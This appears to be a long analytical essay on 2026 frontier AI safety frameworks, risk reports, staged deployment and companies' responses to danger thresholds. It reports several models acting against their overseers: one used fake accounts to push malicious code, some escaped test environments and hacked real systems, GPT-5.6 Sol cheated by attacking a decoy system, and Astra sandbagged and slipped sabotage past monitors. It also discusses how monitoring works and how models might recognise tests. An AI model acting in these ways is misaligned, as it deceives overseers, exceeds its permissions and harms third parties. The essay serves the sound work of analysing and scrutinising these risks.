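OpenAI and Google DeepMind require safeguards against this kind of misuse only for external deployment. Google DeepMind reasons that background checks and access restrictions are enough to manage the risk from its own staff. This makes it important to identify insiders correctly, and Anthropic recently found that it had badly misjudged who counted as one.

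### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

After a pilot in 2025, Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second on 14 August. The second report is 186 pages long and describes the situation as of 15 July. It covers risks from misalignment, automated AI research, and known and novel weapons. Anthropic rated none of these risks higher than "low".

The part about known weapons contains the most worrying disclosure. Anthropic uses filters, called classifiers, to block dangerous answers from models that might help someone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal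 use had turned off the filters and the logging of suspicious traffic.

When Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything users had written on the platforms in that period. Of the 1,197 transcripts the model marked as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming by others, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, but it now thinks similar undiscovered gaps are more likely than it did before.

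Anthropic revised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" because the first report had left out the feedback platforms. Testing a filter shows how often it stops dangerous requests, but not whether it is running everywhere it should be.

#### The argument about misalignment

The longest argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns misalignment. Roughly, a process inside a model counts as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds:

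- misalignment it already knows about
- unknown misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it appears across a broad range of situations
- unknown misalignment that depends on context and appears so rarely that training and testing could miss it

It then breaks each kind into three factors:

*risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

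The total risk is the sum over the three kinds. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its inputs. Anthropic argues for the result with eight claims and states its confidence in most of them in words.

| Anthropic's claim | Its wording | Mowshowitz's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | "unlikely" | Probably right for now, but the evidence is weak |
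| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | "low" | Reasonable if only catastrophic harm counts |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | "very unlikely" | Agrees, though not because of the arguments given |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | "low", with less confidence than claim 3 | Probably right, but the argument rests mostly on past experience |
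| 5. Safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | "likely" | Sceptical, especially about a model copying itself out of the company |
| 6. Safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | "somewhat likely" | Disagrees: if nobody detected the problem, nobody is likely to have dealt with it |
| 7. Anthropic has considered the important threats | "sufficient" | Disagrees |
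| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone created deliberately | "low" | This alone makes "low" the least the overall rating could be |

Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the first, about covert capabilities, were false. These are the abilities a model would need to work against its developers unnoticed, such as reasoning about a plan without writing the reasoning down. Anthropic's models do badly on tests of these abilities, but a model that was good at hiding things might also hide that skill from the tests.

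Claim 7 is based on eight specific routes to catastrophe, including secret flaws in code, corrupted training data and interference with government decisions. Mowshowitz objects that showing how you would stop eight dangers you thought of in advance is little evidence that you could stop one you hadn't thought of. The objection seems right, and it applies to any assessment that begins with a list of threats.

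Anthropic names four main limitations of its argument:

- models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes
- relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow
- models might recognise tests more often than it believes
- misalignment that depends on context might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects

These qualifications are serious because each concerns one of the main claims. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported February's rating of "very low", but it raised the rating to "low" because of uncertainty following incidents in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) gives the same reason for the change. The correction was sensible, but it means the formal argument didn't determine the rating.

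Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft for omissions. After 24 minutes, Claude called the section candid and largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It noted that some tests had leaked into training data and that Anthropic had redacted an important incident in full. It also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise the rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The review was not independent, because Claude is Anthropic's own model, but it included information that readers could not have found elsewhere.

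#### The argument about automated research

Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence than in February. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products and systems. The company says AI has made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. Anthropic's clearest tests no longer help much because recent models already score too high for further improvement to show.

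The report also covers Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a general index of capability it was only about 1.5 points ahead, with a wide margin of error. The size of the improvement therefore looks quite different on two reasonable measures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

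### Thresholds in words

Between the two Risk Reports, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to cover a model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic concluded that its models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one.

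There is a good case for the new definition. It is more precise about the attackers (for example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes) and about the expertise they lack, which perhaps only hundreds of people have. It also gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline. If a shortage of experts now prevents such weapons, the right test is whether a model can replace those experts. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook others. A model might make novel weapons more likely by making many ordinary scientists somewhat better, even if it can't replace a top specialist.

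Mowshowitz no longer takes thresholds literally. He expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one. If he is right, the thresholds mainly help a company organise its own judgement, and outsiders can't use them to predict what it will do. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes to the company's policy in October as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when a definition turns out to be poor, but as with Anthropic's change to ASL-3 in May 2025, outsiders can't tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or avoiding a burden.

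Testing would be difficult even if the thresholds were worded precisely. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded from automated and human-run tests that the model could not replace the experts needed for a novel weapon. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and criticised how much the finding depends on human-run tests. The latest automated test it knew of for this threshold dated from May 2026. Human-run tests are more realistic but slow, so a company that releases models every few months can't easily repeat them for each one.

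### Models that recognise a test

A risk assessment relies on a model behaving in tests much as it would in use, an assumption that is becoming harder to defend. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code past a real developer and used fake accounts to pressure that person. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested.

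Suppose, for example, that a safe model passes a test 99% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. A safe model is then about five times as likely to pass, so a pass is useful evidence of safety. But if the dangerous model recognises the test 90% of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 92% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), and a pass is almost no evidence of safety.

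In the Risk Report, Anthropic argues that models' awareness that they are being tested only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and more so if the model is dangerous. His argument is stronger, since the tests have to catch dangerous models.

The companies mainly respond by looking at more than how models behave in tests. Anthropic plans to examine what happens inside its models and to test whether its auditing methods can find hidden problems. It also monitors how its staff use models. Google DeepMind promises periodic assessments once a model reaches the company's threshold for stealth and situational awareness, and may monitor the model's written reasoning in risky internal uses.

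Monitoring has failed too. Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models had hacked real websites. Mowshowitz points out that the company had not noticed the incidents until events at OpenAI prompted the review. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the company had not fully answered whether there were others.

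### No agreed scale of acceptable risk

None of the three frameworks gives a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, and the companies' criteria differ. OpenAI asks whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind asks whether the increase in the likelihood of harm is acceptable, and says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Anthropic explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

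Suppose a release might lead to an attack that kills 10,000 people. If the chance is one in a thousand each year, the expected toll is ten deaths a year, compared with one death a century if the chance is one in a million. A company could call either risk "acceptable" without contradicting its framework.

Google DeepMind is unusually open about the trade-off between security and innovation. It recognises that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, yet it recommends only Security Level 2+ for such a model. This level adds to RAND's second level measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. The company reasons that defenders could also use AI and society could adapt, so the benefits of stronger security probably don't justify the harm to innovation. Someone responsible for protecting a hospital network from these attacks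 might weigh the trade-off differently.

Google DeepMind defends its reliance on judgement by pointing out that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. That is a fair reason to avoid false precision, since an invented probability could be worse than an honest "low". But it doesn't explain why the company that benefits from a release should also decide how much risk other people must accept. Anthropic itself writes in its policy that outside bodies should probably decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough, and that countries should harmonise the standards of evidence.

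## What staged deployment means and what the companies promised about it

When testing can't establish whether a model is safe, a company can limit who uses it while gathering more evidence. In a staged deployment, the company releases the model first to its own staff, then to selected outsiders, then to the public. Before each step, it decides whether the evidence so far justifies wider access.

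A simple delay differs from staged deployment because nobody new gets the model and the company learns only from its own further testing. A waitlist also lets people in gradually, but if the company uses one because computing capacity is scarce, the pace depends on how many chips it has. Some access controls are permanent, so vetted users keep access to something the public doesn't get. To tell whether a release is really staged, it helps to ask which findings would move the model to the next stage and which would move it back.

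### The stages and what a company can undo

The table lists the usual stages. Companies sometimes skip one or run two at once.

| Stage | What the company can learn | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training | How abilities develop, and whether the model cheats on its training tasks | Almost everything, by stopping the run or going back to an earlier copy, unless the model has already acted on outside systems |
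| Internal use | How the model behaves in long, real tasks | Staff access, but not easily the code the model has written or its influence on later models |
| Government and outside testers | What the company's own testers missed, including dangers that only people with classified knowledge can judge | The testers' access |
| Vetted customers | How the model performs on real systems, and which flaws it finds in them | Individual accounts, but not what customers have already learned |
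| General release | How people actually misuse the model and get around its filters | Access for everyone, but not attacks that have already happened |
| Published weights | Only what outsiders choose to report | Nothing |

While a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can change its safeguards for all users at once. For example, Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* widened the company's filters to block new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Nobody can do this once the weights are published, because people can copy the file and run the model on their own machines, where the company's filters don't apply and its staff can't see what users are doing. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a year later, every copy will still have it.

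Staged release began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it considered too dangerous to release in full. It published a small version first and larger ones over the following months, ending with the full model's weights in November. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, OpenAI's policy team, under Jack Clark, decided to hold the model back, while Dario Amodei led the research team that had built it. Clark and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.

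OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, and could not take back any version it had published. Companies now usually release their strongest models by giving the same model to more and more people. They keep the weights, so they can still reverse most steps.

### What the companies put in writing

None of the three companies promises in its safety framework to release models in steps. The frameworks set no minimum time for any stage, and they don't list findings that would require returning a model to an earlier stage. The companies do make promises about particular stages, which the table lists for the framework versions in force in early December 2026.

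| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Strong security for a High model; a halt for a Critical one until OpenAI has specified strict enough safeguards | A delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors | Security that the company judges adequate |
| Internal use | The same security, but no safeguards against misuse by staff | A published analysis within 30 days of recognising that an internal model is significantly riskier | An acceptable level of risk before high-risk uses, for automated research and loss of control only |
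| Outside testers | Testing "when available and feasible", if OpenAI decides the release warrants it | Outside evaluations "as appropriate" | May put off the full assessment if only a few trusted testers get the model |
| Vetted customers | No separate step | Exemptions from some filters for trusted users | No separate step |
| General release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | ASL-3 protections, plus a published analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones | A full assessment, and approval of the remaining risk |

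Anthropic's promise on internal use mostly takes effect after that use has begun. The 30 days begin when the company concludes that a model is significantly riskier, by which time staff may have used it for weeks. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how it decided to deploy such a model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The Responsible Scaling Officer must also approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but the policy doesn't say which decisions are relevant.

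The promise about trusted users is a form of access control. In October 2024, Anthropic said it would judge potential partners on their general trustworthiness and on how beneficial their work was. This vetting would make up for looser filters. A vetted biologist might get answers that the public can't, and would keep that access however long the model had been on the market.

The frameworks also indirectly limit which model weights the companies can publish. Anthropic couldn't publish the weights of its current models and still keep its promise to maintain ASL-3 filters and protection against theft. To publish the weights of a model with High capability, OpenAI would need safeguards that still work after strangers try to remove them, and nobody yet knows how to build those reliably.

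### Release practice in 2026

The companies often did more than they had promised in writing. The clearest case is Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Amodei's account, reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had the first of these models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners, which used the models to defend computer systems.

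This was a staged deployment in the full sense, because the company made general release depend on better safeguards. But Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, so it did not require the company to wait and would not stop it from releasing the next such model immediately.

The family now has two names, Fable for the general public's version and Mythos for models with more restricted access. The split lets security professionals use abilities that would be risky to offer to everyone. But unless Anthropic intends to open Mythos to the public eventually, the restriction is permanent access control and no longer a way to find out whether a wider release would be safe.

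OpenAI also vets users. In February 2026 it began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. People who verify their identity can use its models for defensive security work with fewer refusals, and companies can apply for the same access for their teams. A separate, invitation-only tier was for researchers who needed more permissive models. As at Anthropic, a user's identity and purpose determine what the model will do for them.

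Google's staging is partly geographical. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says it expands models and products around the world in phases to allow time for safety work in different languages and regions. This makes sense for ordinary harms, which vary between languages, but does little against a terrorist who can use the English version. For Gemini 3, the previous generation, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google also says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while its safety framework does not name the approving body.

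#### Testing by governments

Government institutes can bring knowledge that companies lack, especially about weapons and the methods of hostile states. The British institute depends on companies for access to their models. Its American counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release.

According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), a US executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. This lets the government test the model before vetted customers use it, which is the right order if testing might reveal a reason to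 stop even a limited release.

The programme is voluntary, however, and 30 days is the maximum, so a company that offered access for three days would still be taking part. Government testers also can't learn much about how a model behaves over months of use, and their findings matter only if the company acts on them.

### Anthropic's steps of 30 November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) called for the industry to slow down and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own, four of which hold a model back in some way.

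| What Anthropic holds back | Until when |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse filters meet the standard it thinks more capable models need |
| Pretraining of its next model | January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks |
| Use of a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training, as an experiment |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Anthropic had done more testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls (Amodei describes this step in the past tense) |

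The first two are easy to confuse. Pretraining is the first and usually longest phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data, so delaying it affects a model that doesn't exist yet. The pause in general release affects models that Anthropic has already built, and it has no end date. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model, but Amodei's own words, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), apply them to pretraining.

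According to Johnson, Amodei explained the release pause by writing that the filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He did not specify which filters fell short. Less than two months earlier, Anthropic had declared one of its safety goals complete ahead of schedule. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding ways around the company's biological weapons filters. Anthropic compared the system with the results of public bug bounties held between April and September. The two announcements are compatible, since a better way of attacking filters should reveal more of their weaknesses.

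Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. OpenAI had paused some training in August, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic also paused some training after incidents in July. Amodei said that no incident prompted the pretraining delay, and that it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

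Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier". It is meant as a small first step towards preventing models from building their own successors without human guidance. Amodei thinks a legal waiting period should start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, so the wait Anthropic is trying out is at most about a quarter as long as he recommends.

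Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company, with access to its models similar to that of employees.

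#### How much time the steps buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the 42-day pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this figure. The effect is presumably small because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, and the later run benefits from their work.

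The 14-day wait does more in the group's model, although it sounds like the smaller step, because it applies to one model after another.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

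These are medians of wide distributions, and the figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. I trust the comparison more than the numbers. Waiting before using each new model to help build the next one slows the process that produces dangerous capabilities, while starting one training run late mostly doesn't.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That can also be true, because if Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay could use up half of it while barely changing when dangerous models arrive. Postponing those models was also not the main purpose. If the six weeks make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be far more valuable than the estimate suggests.

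Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next phase of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a deception. The embedded evaluators could help outsiders check, if they are free to publish what they find.

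Anthropic's safety framework does not yet commit the company to any of these steps. Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise them over time, but the July version was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. The company could therefore end the release pause or drop the 14-day wait without breaking its policy.

### What a company can learn from limited exposure

The main argument for staging is that some problems appear only in use, because customers bring tasks that testers, working from a list of dangers, did not think of. If a problem appears when the model has a thousand users rather than a hundred million, it harms fewer people and the company can still withdraw the model.

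Staging can also give defenders a temporary head start. Anthropic's partners had several months to use Mythos-class models to look for software flaws before the public could use them. But by October, Constantin reports, Anthropic was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits, about eight months after Anthropic first had a model of this class. The head start was much more valuable if defenders used it to fix important flaws than if they only found them.

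A small stage is a poor way to detect rare misuse, however. Suppose 1,000 people use a model and none of them does anything seriously harmful. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate of such misuse could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of users, or 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Among 100 million users, that would be 300,000 people.

The real position is worse, because the company chose the first 1,000 for being trustworthy, so their good behaviour is almost no evidence of what a criminal would do with the model. Vetted access is useful for finding accidents, common failures and flaws in the software that customers test, but a company still needs determined attackers to test the model on its behalf before it opens the model to everyone.

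### Unequal access, internal risk and pressure from rivals

A company that stages a release chooses who benefits first. With Mythos, Anthropic's partners could use one of the best tools available to search their own systems for weaknesses, while everyone else had to wait for the partners' fixes. This may be unavoidable if the alternative is to give attackers the tool at the same time, but it gives a private company a lot of influence over whose systems are safest. Early government access is a related concern, and the Internet Governance Project finds the growing connection between AI developers and US national security agencies potentially troublesome.

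Staging also does little to reduce risks inside the company. Any risk from internal use of the Mythos-class models began in February, however carefully Anthropic managed their release in June. Johnson notes that during the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked real systems. Holding back a public release would not have prevented those incidents. Delaying release can even increase internal risk, because it gives a company more time to use its best model privately to build the next one. Of Anthropic's November steps, the 14-day wait and the limits on internal deployment address internal risk most directly.

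Delaying a release can also let competitors catch up. Amodei said that holding back the Mythos-class models had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic had cited competitive pressure when it weakened its policy in February. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw little sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

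Anthropic's record suggests that the pressure is real but that a company can resist it for a while. Anthropic held Mythos-class models back for about four months and still had some of the strongest public models at the end of the year. Its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the November announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the delays to harm it seriously. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and a six-week delay is much easier to sustain than holding a model back for a year while a rival sells something equally capable.

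## What the companies did when their own danger thresholds were reached

Since 2025, each of the three companies has had at least one model close enough to a danger threshold to test an if-then commitment. Anthropic's policy did not require any of the delays it announced in November 2026, so those delays don't show how a company treats such a commitment when a model reaches the threshold.

### The first precautionary findings

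On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower of the company's two weapons thresholds, which then also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could give a novice significant help with such weapons, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required it to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" unless it could show that the model was far enough below that threshold.

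Anthropic therefore had to apply filters that would withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security that would protect the model's weights from attackers other than states. It also had to test the model again to confirm that it did not need the next level of protection, ASL-4.

This was a good rule for when test results are unclear, because doubt led to more protection. It was also fairly easy to follow. Anthropic had already worked out what ASL-3 involved, and it released the model on the day it announced the protections, so outsiders saw no delay. But the protections were weaker than they looked. Eight days before the announcement, Anthropic had narrowed the insider threats that ASL-3 covered, and the biological weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms from that same month until April 2026.

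OpenAI took a similar approach. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how, in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, the company set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as its first model to reach that threshold. This too was a precaution, as OpenAI had no firm evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

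More than a year later, OpenAI still had no firm answer and again rated a model High in biology as a precaution, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests, but two of those may have become too easy to be informative, and the company wrote that laboratory studies might still change its conclusion. A precautionary rating can therefore last a long time. That does little harm if the safeguards are affordable, but a company would find it much harder to accept if the rating required a halt.

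Google DeepMind's first findings involved its alert thresholds, which come before its Critical Capability Levels. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and the company said it would speed up its work on safeguards. A later model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company released both models. Its framework required a closer look and a response plan at this stage, so these cases provide little evidence of what it would do at a Critical Capability Level.

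### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI faced a harder test in the summer of 2026, because its framework required a halt in development at the Critical level. *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face. Astra played no part in that attack, but the two events overlapped, so it is difficult to tell what the threshold itself changed.

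| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI suspends research runs in which frontier models can execute code or reach the internet |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
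| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are good enough for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing Astra |

#### The evidence

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI didn't fully trust the result because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

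The most important evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. Experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. According to the system card, Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

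Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in its main test, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI could have justified rating Astra only High by citing Irregular's findings, or by arguing that a browser and an operating system are not "many". To its credit, it chose the stricter rating.

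#### The pause and what caused it

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some training of Astra. It kept larger runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Fortune notes that the Preparedness Framework committed OpenAI to a pause at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also presents the slowdown as required by the framework.

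OpenAI probably paused training more because of the Hugging Face incident and a general worry about its models than because of the threshold. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, when OpenAI described it in the past tense, it began by about 4 August, before OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability. In its September account, OpenAI places the pause after the Hugging Face incident and says it was meant to harden the company's training systems. However, OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

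OpenAI took some other measures as a direct result of the finding on Astra. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet its new security rules, and a significant number of these tasks were still paused on 18 August. It also began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools, having previously required it only during training and evaluation.

In its framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified strict enough safeguards. OpenAI stopped the work that broke its new rules and let the rest continue. This is a defensible way to apply the promise, especially while the company only suspected that Astra was Critical. But the framework had not specified the safeguards, so OpenAI wrote the rules in the same weeks that it decided which work complied with them. By the time it formally rated Astra Critical, it had decided that the safeguards were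 sufficient, so the public never saw a period in which OpenAI accepted that a model was both Critical and unsafe to develop further.

#### The cost of monitoring

In the new system, detectors examine activity inside the model as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any available written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity.

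A serious problem could therefore continue for about an hour after detection. That response is quick compared with the 12 hours Astra needed to break into the operating system, but slow against a model that already has a working attack.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the model runs it covers. The figure varies a lot between tasks and does not represent an increase in OpenAI's total computing use. Unlike a two-week pause, monitoring is a continuing burden on a company competing for scarce chips. OpenAI also wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", but gave no figure.

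#### The grounds for release

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. After a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. They relied on an internal report that the system card only summarizes.

To justify releasing Astra, OpenAI had to address the danger that criminals could use it to attack others and the danger that it could attack someone without being asked. On misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran this test without the filters that check the model's answers in ordinary use. Four outside companies tested the whole system and found no way around it that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's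 own automated attacks did find new ways around it, which the company then worked to block.

Although OpenAI released Astra broadly, it also limited who could use much of the cyber ability that made the model Critical. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a demonstration attack, compared with 92% through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the release would start with a limited set of organisations and reach all paying ChatGPT subscribers "over the coming days", so the first stage was short.

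To test for unauthorised attacks, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking a decoy security system. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that having no failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

The caution matters because Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past them. The UK AI Security Institute found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve half of a set of mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. The institute had little time, could not complete its tests of Astra as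 an agent, and made no claim about how well monitoring works overall.

OpenAI argues that monitoring is a second layer of protection and that Astra is less inclined to misbehave in the first place. That may be true, but the evidence comes largely from tests of how Astra behaves, and those tests are less informative when a model is better at hiding things. In releasing Astra, OpenAI judged that its lower inclination to misbehave outweighed its greater ability to hide things. Outsiders can see this trade-off in the system card, but the card does not give them enough information to check OpenAI's judgement.

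### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

Anthropic disclosed its next major finding in a share prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the successive versions and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic said about automated research |
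|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk Report | AI had sped up progress, but by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Original prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration before |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
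| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

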